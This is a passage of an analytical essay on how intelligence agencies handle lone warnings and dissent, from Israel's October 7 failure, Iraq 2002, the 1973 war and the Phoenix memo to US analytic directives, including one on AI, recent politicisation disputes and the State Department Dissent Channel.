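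Weeks before the attack, Unit 8200 also wrote a report, "Detailed End-to-End Raid Training", which warned that Hamas planned to take 200 to 250 hostages. *Israeli Intelligence Misses Again* (Harding, 2024) gives two accounts of what happened next. Junior officials said they had flagged the report to senior officers, who ignored them. Army sources said the unit had neither drawn clear conclusions nor sent the report to the highest-ranking officials. On 1 October a junior officer in the Gaza Division came across the report and recognised its importance, but discussed it only with other junior people.

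### The signs of the last night

At about 9 p.m. on 6 October, Israel's domestic security service, the Shin Bet, reported that Hamas was switching on Israeli SIM cards in Gaza, which its fighters could use in their phones after crossing the border. Intelligence officials reassured commanders that this had happened many times before, according to The Jerusalem Post. Michigan Public (2025), citing the Shin Bet's own inquiry, reported that the service discounted the 45 cards because a similar number had appeared a year earlier, though it still sent an alert at 3:03 a.m.

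Harmless precedents are a reason for calm, but a weak one when there are only a few of them. Suppose that the cards had come on five times before and nothing had followed. Even if one activation in five preceded an attack, five harmless ones in a row would still happen about a third of the time:

$$0.8^5\approx0.33$$

Army investigators counted at least five warning signs that night, and officers had an innocent explanation for each, according to Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*. Around 4 a.m., before the attack began at 6:29, Halevi held a call with the heads of Southern Command and operations. Ilnai (2024) reports in *Revealed* that Halevi asked for only measured steps, to avoid exposing intelligence sources, and that nobody from the Intelligence Directorate took part.

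Hanan Gefen, a former commander of Unit 8200, thinks the main failure that night was that nobody put the reports together. Lappin's *'There was no focal point on Oct. 7'* quotes him as saying that reports from the Shin Bet, surveillance and other units were "streaming in separately". The reports worried the commanders but didn't persuade them to act, and they decided to wait until 8 a.m.

Aggregation would have helped here if it had added up the evidence instead of averaging opinions about it. Suppose that the chance of an attack on any given night is one in 10,000, and that each of five independent signs is three times as likely before an attack as on an ordinary night. Together the signs multiply the odds by

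$$3^5=243$$

and the chance of an attack rises to about 2.4%, just above the 2% threshold used earlier. If five officers each saw one sign, each would put the chance at about 0.03%, and so would the average of the five. The real signs were probably not independent, however. All of them could have come from a Hamas exercise or from Hamas fearing an Israeli strike, and in that case multiplying them would exaggerate the danger.

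### What the inquiries established

The Israeli army's own inquiries, published in February 2025, found that intelligence officers had assumed for years that Hamas was pragmatic and deterred, without anyone seriously discussing the question "what if we're wrong?" (Krämer, 2025, *IDF admits grave failures ahead of October 7 Hamas attacks*). On the night before the attacks, no intelligence body at any level carried out a structured assessment of the situation.

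In November 2025 a committee under a retired general, Sami Turgeman, reported on the quality of 25 of these inquiries after interviewing about 80 officials. According to Israel National News, one of the six causes it named for the failure was that the army had not dealt properly with the "Jericho Wall" plan. The committee rejected the idea that the army had lacked information. The official summary, quoted in JNS's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*, says the intelligence "could and should have led to an alert" if analysts had examined it properly. According to press reports summarised by All Israel News, the committee also found that nobody had monitored the plan continuously from August 2022 until the attack.

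The committee also concluded that the army had still not adequately investigated how it handled the plan. The chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, gave that task to another retired general, Roni Numa, and the testimony about V. and her few allies comes from his panel. In July 2026 Numa said its work was still under way. Zamir had meanwhile dismissed several senior officers, and in October 2026 he gave V. an award for "intellectual courage and professionalism".

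None of these army inquiries covered politicians. Jones and Pinfold argue that the intelligence agencies deferred to assumptions set by the prime minister's office, which an investigation of officers alone can't test. Hanauer and Connell place more of the blame on leaders than on analysts, but they also note that military intelligence made little use of formal methods for considering alternative views, which left dissenters outside any formal analytic process. V. could keep sending emails, but nobody had a duty to answer her evidence point by point.

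### Did Unit 8200's turn to AI silence its analysts?

In December 2024 the Washington Post published an investigation of AI in the Israeli army, which the NZ Herald reprinted. Three people familiar with Unit 8200 told the Post that its leaders had reorganised it around engineering, cut the number of Arabic specialists and disbanded some groups that did not work on data mining. One of them said that by October 2023, 60% of the staff worked in engineering and technical jobs, twice the share of a decade earlier.

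Two former senior military leaders told the Post that this had eroded a "culture of warning", in which even low-level analysts could easily brief top commanders, and that the change was a significant reason for the surprise. Their example was an experienced analyst who had brought Hamas's plans to light but could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time. The description fits V. Former officials also complained that reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from a person or an algorithm. A commander who wanted to question a finding therefore didn't know who, if anyone, to ask.

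The army told the Post that it was "off the mark" to claim its use of AI endangers lives, that the tools made its work more accurate, and that an officer had to approve every recommendation. The army was responding to criticism of how it chose targets for air strikes, and its statement did not address whether analysts could still reach commanders. Yossi Sariel, who led Unit 8200 at the time, declined through the army to comment to the Post, but in February 2025 he told fellow commanders that he had failed in his mission.

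*October 7th massacre* (Israel National News, 2026) quotes Numa as "very shocked" that serious people in the units had believed speech-to-text software could replace Arabic specialists. He was speaking at a public event while his inquiry was still going on, so this is his opinion and not yet a finding.

No public source shows that an algorithm scored, filtered out or discarded V.'s warning. Officers read and answered her emails. The claim that the reorganisation made it harder for her to go over their heads is plausible, but it rests on former officials whom the Post did not name. Records of how often junior analysts briefed top commanders before and after the reorganisation would be better evidence, but nobody has published any. Israeli intelligence also ignored a junior officer's correct warning in 1973, long before it had such software.

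One person familiar with the unit's data-mining efforts told the Post that Hamas used the Arabic word for watermelon as code for a bomb, and that the system couldn't distinguish the code from the fruit. "Do I really want to hear about every watermelon in Gaza?" the person asked. Arabic specialists would make fewer such mistakes, but they could not have listened to every call.

### Iraq, 2002: a dissent that reached the page

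In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a joint assessment of Iraq's weapons, called a National Intelligence Estimate. Most of the agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. A main piece of evidence was Iraq's attempt to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, which CIA analysts thought were for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium.

Specialists at the Energy Department, who knew more about centrifuges than anyone else in the government, disagreed. The tubes were a poor fit for a centrifuge but closely matched those Iraq had used for years in 81-millimetre rockets. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) accepted their technical judgment and added that Iraq's activities were not compelling evidence of a comprehensive effort to build a bomb.

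Unlike V., these dissenters thought the threat was smaller than the majority did, so a rule that protected only warnings of danger would not have protected their view. The specialists were right about the tubes. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that the information available before the war had pointed to rockets, and the American team that searched Iraq after the invasion found no sign that the nuclear programme had restarted after 1991. The Robb-Silberman commission, which President George W. Bush appointed to examine the failure, reported in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments about Iraq's weapons.

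The estimate included INR's dissent among its key judgments and printed a fuller version of its argument about the tubes at the back. But several things made the dissent look weaker than it was. One was that the army's National Ground Intelligence Center supported the CIA's position. Its experts on conventional weapons said that the tubes were very unlikely to be for rockets. The Robb-Silberman commission judged that these experts could and should have examined the matter more thoroughly. Agencies that trusted them were relying on one mistaken analysis, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

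The Energy Department rejected the argument about the tubes but agreed, on other evidence, that Iraq was restarting its programme. Anyone who counted agencies on the main question would therefore have found only INR dissenting, although the best technical experts had rejected the majority's main physical evidence.

The public version of the estimate, released the same month, said that "most intelligence specialists" thought the tubes were for centrifuges but that "some" thought they were probably for conventional weapons. Both statements were accurate, but readers could not tell from them that "some" included the government's leading centrifuge experts.

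INR also made mistakes. It accepted the incorrect judgments that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and it believed that Iraq was making at least a limited effort to acquire nuclear weapons capabilities. The case supports listening to specialists on the point they know best more than it supports trusting a habitual dissenter on everything. The intelligence failure later helped bring about new US analytic standards.

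### The Egyptian front, 1973

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Israeli military intelligence had assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft and missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Israelis call this assumption "the conception". Its defenders could explain the Egyptian troops gathering along the Suez Canal as part of an exercise that Egypt had announced.

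In two reports dated 1 and 3 October 1973, Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer in Israel's Southern Command, argued that Egypt was using a military exercise to disguise preparations for a full-scale assault. He based this on the Egyptian army's movements along the Suez Canal. His superior, Lieutenant Colonel David Gedaliah, did not send the reports to headquarters and left their conclusion out of the command's assessment. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, said he first heard of the reports after the war.

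The Agranat Commission, the state inquiry into the war, drew attention to the two reports. It recommended removing Zeira and several other intelligence officers, including Gedaliah, and blamed their failure above all on stubborn belief in the conception. Its recommendations also led to a unit assigned to argue against prevailing views.

It is less clear that headquarters would have listened to Siman-Tov, because its analysts already had much of the same evidence. On 5 October they wrote a report that described the Egyptian deployment in alarming detail but concluded that Egypt probably did not intend to fight. His reports would at least have shown them that an officer closer to the front had drawn the opposite conclusion from similar facts. V.'s emails went directly to the people whose job was to assess the threat, so the army could not claim that they never received her warning.

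Israeli officers studied the 1973 failure for decades. According to Gefen, one lesson was that each level of command needed a central point for responding to intelligence. *50 years and one day* (Milshtein, 2026) describes how many of the same patterns, including groupthink and contempt for the enemy, still returned in 2023. Officers could evidently know Siman-Tov's story well and still fail to recognise the next such warning.

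### The Phoenix memo, 2001

In a memo dated 10 July 2001, Kenneth Williams, an FBI agent in Phoenix, raised a suspicion about Bin Ladin and flight schools. He had noticed that several men he was investigating for extremist links were studying aviation in Arizona. He presented his suspicion as a theory worth checking, named no target or date, and sent the memo with routine priority.

Williams's memo went no further than headquarters and New York. At headquarters, analysts discussed it, saw legal difficulties in investigating flight students by nationality, and closed the matter in August without taking it to their unit heads. The 9/11 Commission found in 2004 that the heads of the two headquarters units Williams had addressed did not see the memo until after the attacks. Some agents in New York read it and thought it speculative. They knew that many men from the Middle East learned to fly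 in the United States, and that Bin Ladin had used pilots for his own aircraft.

The commission did not believe prompt action on the memo would have uncovered the plot. None of the hijackers was among the men Williams had named. But the commission thought the memo might have made the FBI take another case more seriously. In August, agents in Minneapolis arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student with extremist views who had made his instructors suspicious. The agents struggled to persuade headquarters that he was dangerous. An analyst who had read the Arizona memo in July would have had reason to connect it to Moussaoui.

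The memo was therefore useful only if it stayed available until related information arrived. Analysts scoring it by itself could fairly have rated it "speculative". But because the file was closed, there was nothing to match a later report against.

### Alarms that proved wrong

In the spring of 1973 Israel received intelligence that Egypt would attack in May. Zeira thought war unlikely, but the chief of staff, David Elazar, was less confident and put the army on alert. Israel moved equipment forward, sped up plans for new units and spent tens of millions of Israeli pounds, but no attack came.

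Zeira had been right in May, and the people who had worried then had been wrong. When similar signs appeared in October, weighting analysts by their track records would have given him more influence just as he was about to make the worst mistake of his career. One earlier forecast is too little to judge anyone by, and this one may not even have been a clear success. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, later wrote that he had not intended to fight in May and had been misleading the Israelis, but others believe that he had planned a war and postponed it.

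The Team B exercise of 1976 is a different kind of counterexample because the dissenters had every advantage that V. lacked. George H. W. Bush, then CIA director, let outside experts see the classified evidence behind the agency's estimates of Soviet nuclear forces and write competing estimates. The best-known panel, led by the historian Richard Pipes, concluded that the CIA had badly underestimated Soviet ambitions and that Soviet leaders were preparing to fight and win a nuclear war.

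Anne Hessing Cahn, who studied the declassified documents in the 1990s, found that many of the panel's specific claims were wrong. For example, the panel projected that the Soviet Union would have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had 235. The panel also looked for evidence that the Soviet navy had a system for detecting submarines without using sound. When it found none, it suggested that the navy might already have deployed one in secret.

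If a lack of evidence supports a warning as well as evidence would, no check can count against it. Williams's theory could have failed a check of flight-school records, and V.'s reading of the exercise depended on what Hamas's units had practised. Pipes and his colleagues made one fair criticism, that CIA analysts tended to assume Soviet planners thought like Americans. But they were selected for their hard-line views, and Bush's experiment showed that a well-supported dissenting team can be as dogmatic as the majority it criticises.

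### Do warnings look clear only afterwards?

Roberta Wohlstetter made the classic case for caution in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She distinguished signals (evidence of what an enemy will do) from noise (the mass of irrelevant or misleading information around them). Before Japan attacked Hawaii in December 1941, American codebreakers were reading its diplomatic messages and officials expected war. But the evidence pointed at least as strongly to other targets, especially in Southeast Asia. After the attack, anyone could pick out the reports that had mentioned Pearl Harbor and ignore the rest.

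Psychologists have measured how much more likely an outcome seems to people who know it happened. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average. Those who had been told that the British won gave it 57%, although everyone had read the same account. The members of an inquiry into an intelligence failure also know the outcome, and being careful cannot make them forget it.

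In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), Richard Betts argued that some intelligence failures are inevitable. Evidence before an attack is usually ambiguous, and experienced people have good reasons for their expectations, which are usually right. Reforms that make an agency more sensitive to warnings also produce more false alarms, and after enough of those its leaders stop responding. Betts added that decision-makers often fail to act on analysts' warnings. He expected reform to bring only modest improvements.

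A successful warning can also look like a false alarm. If a state mobilises in response and the enemy then calls off its attack, nobody can easily prove that the attack would have happened.

Some of the evidence from Gaza supports these arguments. Ynet reports that Hamas came close to carrying out its plan at least twice in 2022 and 2023, around Passover and Israel's Independence Day. An analyst who had correctly warned of one of those planned attacks would have been recorded as wrong because it didn't happen. Raad Saad, who wrote the detailed plan, opposed using it because he expected Israel to destroy Gaza in response, and he lost his post after arguing with Hamas's leaders. An Israeli analyst who thought the plan too reckless to use would have agreed with its author. Even on the night before the October 7 attack, ordinary Nukhba fighters followed their usual routine and received their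 orders only around 4 a.m., according to Israel Hayom's *The errors made by the IDF didn't begin on October 7* (2024).

Nobody has published figures on how many other warnings analysts like V. sent in those years, or how many were false alarms. Without those figures, we can't tell from her success how often a commander should believe a lone analyst.

Wohlstetter's and Betts's arguments explain why officers did not predict the date of an attack or order a costly mobilisation. But they are a weaker defence for failing to invite V. to a meeting, forward Siman-Tov's reports or show Williams's memo to the people he had addressed it to. Those steps would have taken little effort, and they made sense even if the warning was probably wrong. In Iraq, too, a closer comparison of the tubes with known rockets would have taken far less effort than a war.

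The table lists how far each warning got.

| Warning | Stage at which it stopped | What happened there |
|---|---|---|
| V.'s emails, 2023 | First reading and escalation | The division's intelligence officer doubted her scenario and left her out of the discussion; he denies having dismissed her |
| Unit 8200's raid-training report, 2023 | Escalation | Senior officers ignored it, or never received it; accounts differ |
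| SIM cards and other signs, 6–7 October 2023 | Aggregation and decision | Officers explained each sign separately, and the chief of staff ordered only measured steps |
| Energy Department and INR on Iraq's tubes, 2002 | Summary and decision | The estimate printed the dissent, but the public version hid the dissenters' expertise |
| Siman-Tov's reports, 1973 | Escalation | His superior did not send them to headquarters |
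| Phoenix memo, 2001 | Triage | Headquarters analysts closed it before their unit heads saw it |
| Israeli alert, spring 1973 | Did not stop | The army prepared for war, and no attack came |
| Team B, 1976 | Did not stop | The CIA's director gave the panel a full hearing, and many of its claims proved wrong |

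## What do US intelligence standards require to be done with disagreement?

US intelligence agencies have written rules on disagreement, which grew out of the failures over 9/11 and Iraq. The main set is Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which replaced a 2007 version and applies to analysis from every US intelligence agency. It mainly governs what an agency tells the officials who read its reports, and does much less for an analyst whose own office disagrees with her.

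### "Almost no chance"

An analyst who describes a likelihood in words has to use one of two fixed sets of terms.

| Term | Equivalent term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
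| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Fixed terms stop one reader from taking "a serious possibility" to mean 20% while another takes it to mean 80%. But the scale is coarse at low probabilities, where rare threats are, and it has no term for a risk of one in a thousand. In the earlier example, the ten analysts' average of 4.9% was high enough to justify a voice comparison. On this scale it is "almost no chance", the same as 1%, and few officials would order the comparison after reading those words. The tenth analyst's 40% becomes "unlikely".

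The directive doesn't forbid adding a number to the phrase, and another of its standards requires analysts to be as clear and precise as possible. The number matters more than the phrase when analysts are describing a small risk of a disaster.

### Why likelihood and confidence need separate sentences

A report that gives a confidence level must not put it in the same sentence as a likelihood. ODNI's research paper on confidence levels traces this rule to senior readers' confusion over sentences that contained both. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, ordered separate statements in the President's Daily Brief and in joint assessments, and the 2015 directive extended the practice to all the agencies. Confusion persisted, and agencies were still issuing new guidance on the subject in December 2018. The Defense Intelligence Agency had tried a cleaner separation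 in 1976, with percentages for probability and letters for confidence in the sources, but dropped it.

Under the current rule, the analyst who thought she recognised a voice in the "zero hour" message could write: "An attack within days is likely. We have low confidence in this judgment because nobody has confirmed who is speaking." The directive also requires her to explain how her judgment depends on her assumptions and, where appropriate, what new information would change it. In this case, that information would be a voice comparison.

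This rule usefully protects a warning held with low confidence, but it covers only the sentences in a report. It doesn't prohibit a program from marking down the analyst's estimate beforehand because of its "low confidence" label.

### What protects one analyst inside an office?

Reports should also identify and assess plausible alternative hypotheses. The directive calls this particularly important when "low probability events could produce high-impact results", which describes most warnings of an attack. Reports should cover matters such as each alternative's assumptions, likelihood and implications, and list signs that would make it more or less likely.

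But this standard doesn't require that any analyst believe the alternative. An office can meet it with a paragraph on how its main judgment might be wrong, without mentioning that one of its analysts thinks it *is* wrong. The reader will probably take the paragraph as routine caution.

The rule on actual disagreement is one sentence at the end of a standard about explaining changes in judgment. Agencies should fully consider "significant differences in analytic judgment" and bring them to customers' attention. The directive gives the example of a difference "between two IC [intelligence community] analytic elements", which normally means two agencies. Because "such as" introduces the example, a disagreement within one office could count too. The directive doesn't define "significant" or name anyone to decide what qualifies. Presumably the managers who approve the report decide, and they may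 be the people the analyst disagrees with.

The *National Security Act of 1947*, in its current form, goes a little further. It requires the director of national intelligence to ensure that reports document "substantial differences in analytic judgment" and to bring those differences to policymakers' attention. Congress rewrote this duty in 2022, according to the amendment notes on CustomsMobile. The older version covered "differences" without the word "substantial", so the change strengthened the duty but applied it to fewer disagreements. Neither version limits the duty to disputes between agencies or gives an individual analyst a right to have her view printed.

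The text of Directive 203 doesn't mention dissent channels or footnoted alternative views, although *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) credits it with protecting disagreement through both. An agency can add these protections to its own standards, but if it hasn't, its analysts can't claim them under the directive.

Reviews of finished reports help preserve disagreement only indirectly. The U.S. Code's *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity* requires regular reviews by someone who had no part in producing the reports. Reviewers check, among other things, whether a report expresses uncertainty properly and includes alternative analyses where appropriate. They can notice when alternatives are missing, but they can't see an objection that a manager deleted from a draft unless someone kept the earlier version.

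### The ombuds

An analyst who thinks her office has broken the standards can complain to ODNI's ombuds, an official who handles such disputes independently and in confidence. If she works at another agency, she must first exhaust that agency's own procedures, unless she believes they won't keep her complaint confidential. Every agency must designate a person or office to respond to complaints. The ombuds can advise her, arbitrate, make recommendations or open an inquiry. Confidentiality doesn't cover significant misconduct or violations of law or ethics.

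The directive gives the ombuds no power to make an agency print a dissenting analyst's view or hold back a report, and it sets no deadline, so the procedure is of little use for an urgent warning. The procedure covers complaints about bias, political pressure and poor analytic practice, not disputes over who is right. If nine colleagues considered a tenth analyst's evidence fairly and still put the chance of an attack at 1%, she has no grounds for complaint even if the attack happens, unless they hid the disagreement from their readers.

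The CIA has its own Ombudsman for Analytic Objectivity, whom the director appoints from current or former senior officers. The law, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires the ombudsman to investigate complaints, recommend remedies, survey the staff every year, and tell Congress's intelligence committees how many complaints came in and what happened to them. A 2022 law reprinted by CustomsMobile requires a similar yearly report on complaints across the agencies, but it expires in December 2027.

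One inquiry by ODNI's ombuds did concern a minority view. In January 2021 Barry Zulauf, then the ombuds, reported to the Senate Intelligence Committee on the agencies' analysis of foreign threats to the 2020 election. He found that Russia and China analysts had applied different standards, and that some China analysts were reluctant to see their work used to support policies they disliked. John Ratcliffe, then director of national intelligence, wrote that Zulauf had also found CIA managers pressing analysts to withdraw their support for the minority view that China had tried to influence the election.

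The agencies' joint assessment did include that view, but it named only one supporter, the national intelligence officer for cyber issues. Ratcliffe complained that this wrongly made the officer look like the only person who held it. The inquiry brought the dispute to Congress's attention, but not until two months after the election.

### Dissent in a National Intelligence Estimate

The most formal place for disagreement is a National Intelligence Estimate, the kind of joint assessment that the agencies wrote on Iraq in 2002. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts and outside experts at ODNI, is responsible for these estimates. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*, one or more analysts write a draft, and senior officials from all the agencies negotiate over it, sometimes at length. The heads of the relevant agencies and the director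 of national intelligence then formally consider it.

An agency that still disagrees can state its view in a footnote or in the main text. Cold War estimates relied heavily on footnotes, and officials still call dissenting "taking a footnote". More recent estimates often name the dissenting agency and explain its view in the text, so readers are more likely to see who disagrees and why.

The U.S. Code section *National Intelligence Council* requires estimates to include alternative views held by "elements of the intelligence community". The Congressional Research Service quotes a weaker wording, under which the Council included such views "whenever the Council considers appropriate", but the current text does not contain that condition. The "elements" are agencies, so a lone analyst must first persuade the leaders of her own agency, as analysts at INR did before its dissent on Iraq went into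 the estimate. The officer named in the 2021 election assessment was an exception, but he held one of the most senior analytic posts in the government.

Little public evidence shows whether readers notice these dissents. In July 2003 a White House official told reporters that President Bush and his national security adviser had not read the footnotes in the 90-page Iraq estimate. Readers also understand an estimate's conclusions to be the official position of the director of national intelligence, which gives busy readers some reason to stop there. After the Iraq failure, reformers wanted sharp disagreements to appear in daily briefings too, because the briefings influence policymakers more than long estimates do.

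An agency could test this cheaply by giving some officials an estimate with the dissent in a footnote and others the same estimate with the dissent on the first page. A week later, it could ask both groups to say who dissented and why.

### What the AI directive covers, and what it leaves out

ODNI wrote Directive 203 for people who write reports. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that the standards now need to cover the data that goes into AI systems, the prompts analysts use and the reasons for choosing a model. It says a newer directive includes provisions meant to close part of this gap.

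Intelligence Community Directive 505 is ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Avril Haines, the Biden administration's director of national intelligence, signed it on 17 January 2025, three days before President Trump took office. A later technical amendment reflected his orders ending diversity programmes.

Under Directive 505, people remain responsible for analysis that draws on AI. They must be able to review, challenge, and reject or replace AI findings when appropriate. Agencies must keep data traceable between an AI system's inputs and its outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". They must also tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless security or operational reasons prevent it. This disclosure would address the complaint from the former Israeli officials that commanders couldn't tell whether a finding came from a person or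 an algorithm.

The directive does not require an AI system to preserve disagreement among the people whose judgments it uses. It has no rule about keeping individual ratings, showing readers how far the ratings differ, or testing whether a summary omits the minority's reasons.

The provisions it does have would help only partly. The right to challenge a finding helps only people who have seen it. If a program scores the tenth analyst's message below the escalation threshold, the official who could order a check may never learn of the message. Traceability would let an investigator discover after an attack that one analyst had said 40%, but the agency could keep that record without showing it to anyone beforehand. Agencies must also audit their AI's performance, but an audit that measured only overall accuracy could pass a program that missed most of the rare threats.

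The directive has a similar gap on training data. It calls for minimum standards for documenting the data agencies use to train AI, covering at least data that is synthetic, augmented or filled in by estimation. It doesn't mention labels decided by majority vote, so an agency could record that three people labelled each message and throw away their individual votes.

A simple averaging formula might not count as AI under the directive. The directive defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, and that builds models from what it perceives and draws inferences from them. A spreadsheet that takes the median of ten ratings doesn't build a model, but it can hide a warning as completely as a language model can.

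Together, the two directives may still impose some of the missing duty. Directive 505 requires agencies to design AI, "when relevant", so that staff can meet Directive 203, which requires them to bring significant differences to customers' attention. A summarising tool that removed all trace of a dispute between the CIA and the State Department would make this very hard, so an agency that used it would arguably breach both directives. The argument is weaker for one dissenting analyst in an office of ten, because Directive 203 is unclear about whether it covers her dissent.

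### The Venezuela assessment and the Council

These rules are based on the assumption that leaders want to hear analysts' conclusions, and events since 2025 have tested it. Early that year, the National Intelligence Council concluded that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang Tren de Aragua's activities in the United States. The administration was claiming that it was, to justify deportations under a 1798 law. FBI analysts partly disagreed with the Council, and the assessment included their view that some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members migrate.

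According to Just Security, the chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, told the Council's leaders to revise the assessment so that nobody could use it against her or the president. The revised version softened the language but kept the main judgment. Within days of its public release in May 2025, Gabbard dismissed the Council's acting chair and his deputy. Under the U.S. Code, the Council's members serve "at the pleasure of" the director, so they had little job protection. The rules on alternative views had worked in this case, since the text included the FBI's partial dissent, but the two people dismissed had led the work on the majority view.

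*Change and Continuity*, an article published by the CIA, explains that the Council had long depended on analysts across the agencies, above all at the CIA, to draft joint assessments. In *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, Banco and Landay (2026) report for Reuters that the CIA stopped co-writing these assessments in 2025, during a dispute with Gabbard's office. In an updated version of the story, they quote an intelligence official as saying that the CIA had resumed co-writing some of them in recent months.

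Officials disagree about how much damage this did. The CIA told Reuters that it "participates fully" in the Council's work, and an ODNI official said output was close to "historic trendlines". But two people familiar with the matter said production had slowed, and five current and former officials said none of the Council's assessments had focused on the war in Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described staff cuts in July as a wholesale hollowing out of the Council. Jay Clayton, who became director in August 2026, reportedly values the Council more than Gabbard did. But on 23 November, Intelligence Online's *Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA, le DNI Jay Clayton peine* (2026) reported that the CIA was still reluctant to lend it staff.

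An agency that writes its own report can state a dissenting view more sharply than it could in a negotiated text. But an official then has to read several reports and work out where they conflict. Morgan Muir, a former deputy director of national intelligence, told Reuters that the agencies were becoming "little lily pads", and that everybody could pick their own to listen to.

### Nineteen reports retracted or revised

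On 20 February 2026 Ratcliffe, now the CIA's director, ordered 19 of the agency's reports to be retracted or substantially revised. The CIA said in a press release that the reports had failed to meet analytic standards and had not been "independent of political consideration", which Directive 203 requires (CIA, 2026). The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had identified them after reviewing hundreds of reports from the past decade, and the deputy director, Michael Ellis, led an internal review that reached the same conclusion.

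The CIA released redacted versions of three of the documents. One, from 2021, was about women's role in recruiting for violent white extremism. The others covered pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa (2015) and contraceptive shortages during the pandemic (2020).

An agency should be able to withdraw bad analysis, and two reviews are better than one official's decision. But the press release doesn't identify which passages broke which standard, and outsiders can't assess the 16 reports that remain secret. Curlee argues that Ratcliffe offered no evidence and used the standards as a pretext. Directive 203 contains no procedure for retracting a report. Curlee proposes that Congress require that each retraction be explained in writing to the intelligence committees and that any dissents be preserved, which would still let directors overrule their analysts as long as the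 committees were told.

### Have the dismissals made analysts silent?

The administration argues that it is removing political bias that was already there. When Gabbard announced large cuts at ODNI in August 2025, she called the intelligence agencies "rife with abuse of power" and complained of leaks and "politicized weaponization", according to AP's *Gabbard announces 40% cut to workforce at key U.S. intelligence office*. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) quotes her letter to staff, in which she accused two research groups she was closing of "injecting partisan priorities into intelligence projects". ODNI published statements of support from the Republican chairmen of both congressional intelligence committees.

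The best evidence for this case involves analysts whose superiors overruled them. Ratcliffe's review of the 2016 assessment of Russian election interference found that the work was rushed and excessively secret, and that the assessment included the Steele dossier, a collection of unverified claims about Trump, over the objections of senior analysts. Curlee accepts that these were real problems but points out that a bipartisan Senate inquiry had endorsed the assessment. With the 2021 dispute over China, Ratcliffe can cite two cases from before the current administration in which CIA leaders seem to have treated dissenters badly.

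Critics reply that the administration is punishing people for their conclusions. One critic, Curlee, is a former CIA analyst who worked on the National Security Council staff under Biden and Trump. She told Reuters that the Trump White House fired her for being transgender. She cites the dismissals at the Council, the firing of the Defense Intelligence Agency's director after damage assessments that contradicted the president, and Gabbard's revocation of 37 security clearances in August 2025. An analyst who loses a clearance usually loses her livelihood. Eric Brewer, a former Council official quoted by Common Dreams, predicted in May 2025 that the first dismissals would have "a chilling effect".

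She also objects to the White House's release of raw intelligence in July 2026 to support the president's claim that China had interfered in the 2020 election. According to one of the released documents, a three-page CIA note, Chinese leaders had resolved in 2018 to defeat the president. Curlee says the note had no date, no named office and no description of its sources. It may support the minority view from 2021, but without those details no outsider can judge how strongly.

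Two former officials and one current official told Banco and Landay that some analysts now avoid writing assessments that conflict with the White House's views, because they fear retaliation. None said which topics were affected. The claim is plausible, since most people become more careful after watching colleagues lose their jobs, but three anonymous sources can't show how common the behaviour is. Curlee also blames politicised intelligence for the White House's apparent surprise when Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz. But officials may equally have received a warning and ignored it, and protecting analysts would not have prevented that.

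The yearly surveys of analytic objectivity could provide better evidence. The CIA's ombudsman must run one and send the results to Congress, and a newer text of the law on analytic integrity, summarised by PolicyRisk, also requires a survey beyond the CIA. If the questions stayed the same, comparing answers from before and after 2025 would show whether more analysts now feel pressure to change or withhold a judgment. Counting complaints to an ombudsman would be a poor substitute, because frightened analysts might complain less.

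## What does the State Department's Dissent Channel achieve?

The State Department's Dissent Channel lets American diplomats who disagree with US foreign policy write to the Secretary of State without a supervisor's approval, and the department is supposed to reply. Directive 203 does not give intelligence analysts this right. The department designed the channel for policy disputes, but some of the best-known messages also contained warnings about facts.

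### How it began

During the Vietnam War, diplomats had trouble getting bad news to Washington. Harry Kopp, a former diplomat, cites an officer who served at the Saigon embassy in 1967 and recalled colleagues reworking reports to make the South Vietnamese government look better. In 1970 a group of diplomats signed a letter to Secretary of State William Rogers opposing the extension of the war into Cambodia. The letter reached the press, and President Nixon wanted the signers fired, but the department kept them.

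Berndt and Holzer, in *The State Department Dissent Channel*, describe what the department did next. One of them is a department historian, and the other used to oversee the channel. In February 1971 the department said officers who couldn't agree with a report were free to submit a dissenting statement, but it named nobody to receive or answer one. The department issued instructions in November, but the chair of the Open Forum, an association of younger officers, objected that they didn't require anyone to act. The Forum wanted one office to distribute dissents to senior officials and respond to them. On 8 April 1972 the department formally created the channel and gave that job to the Policy Planning Staff, a small office that advises the Secretary.

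The duty to reply came from the younger officers, while management wanted confidentiality. William Macomber, who led the department's reforms, said of dissent that "we want to keep it in the house".

### Who may write, and who must answer

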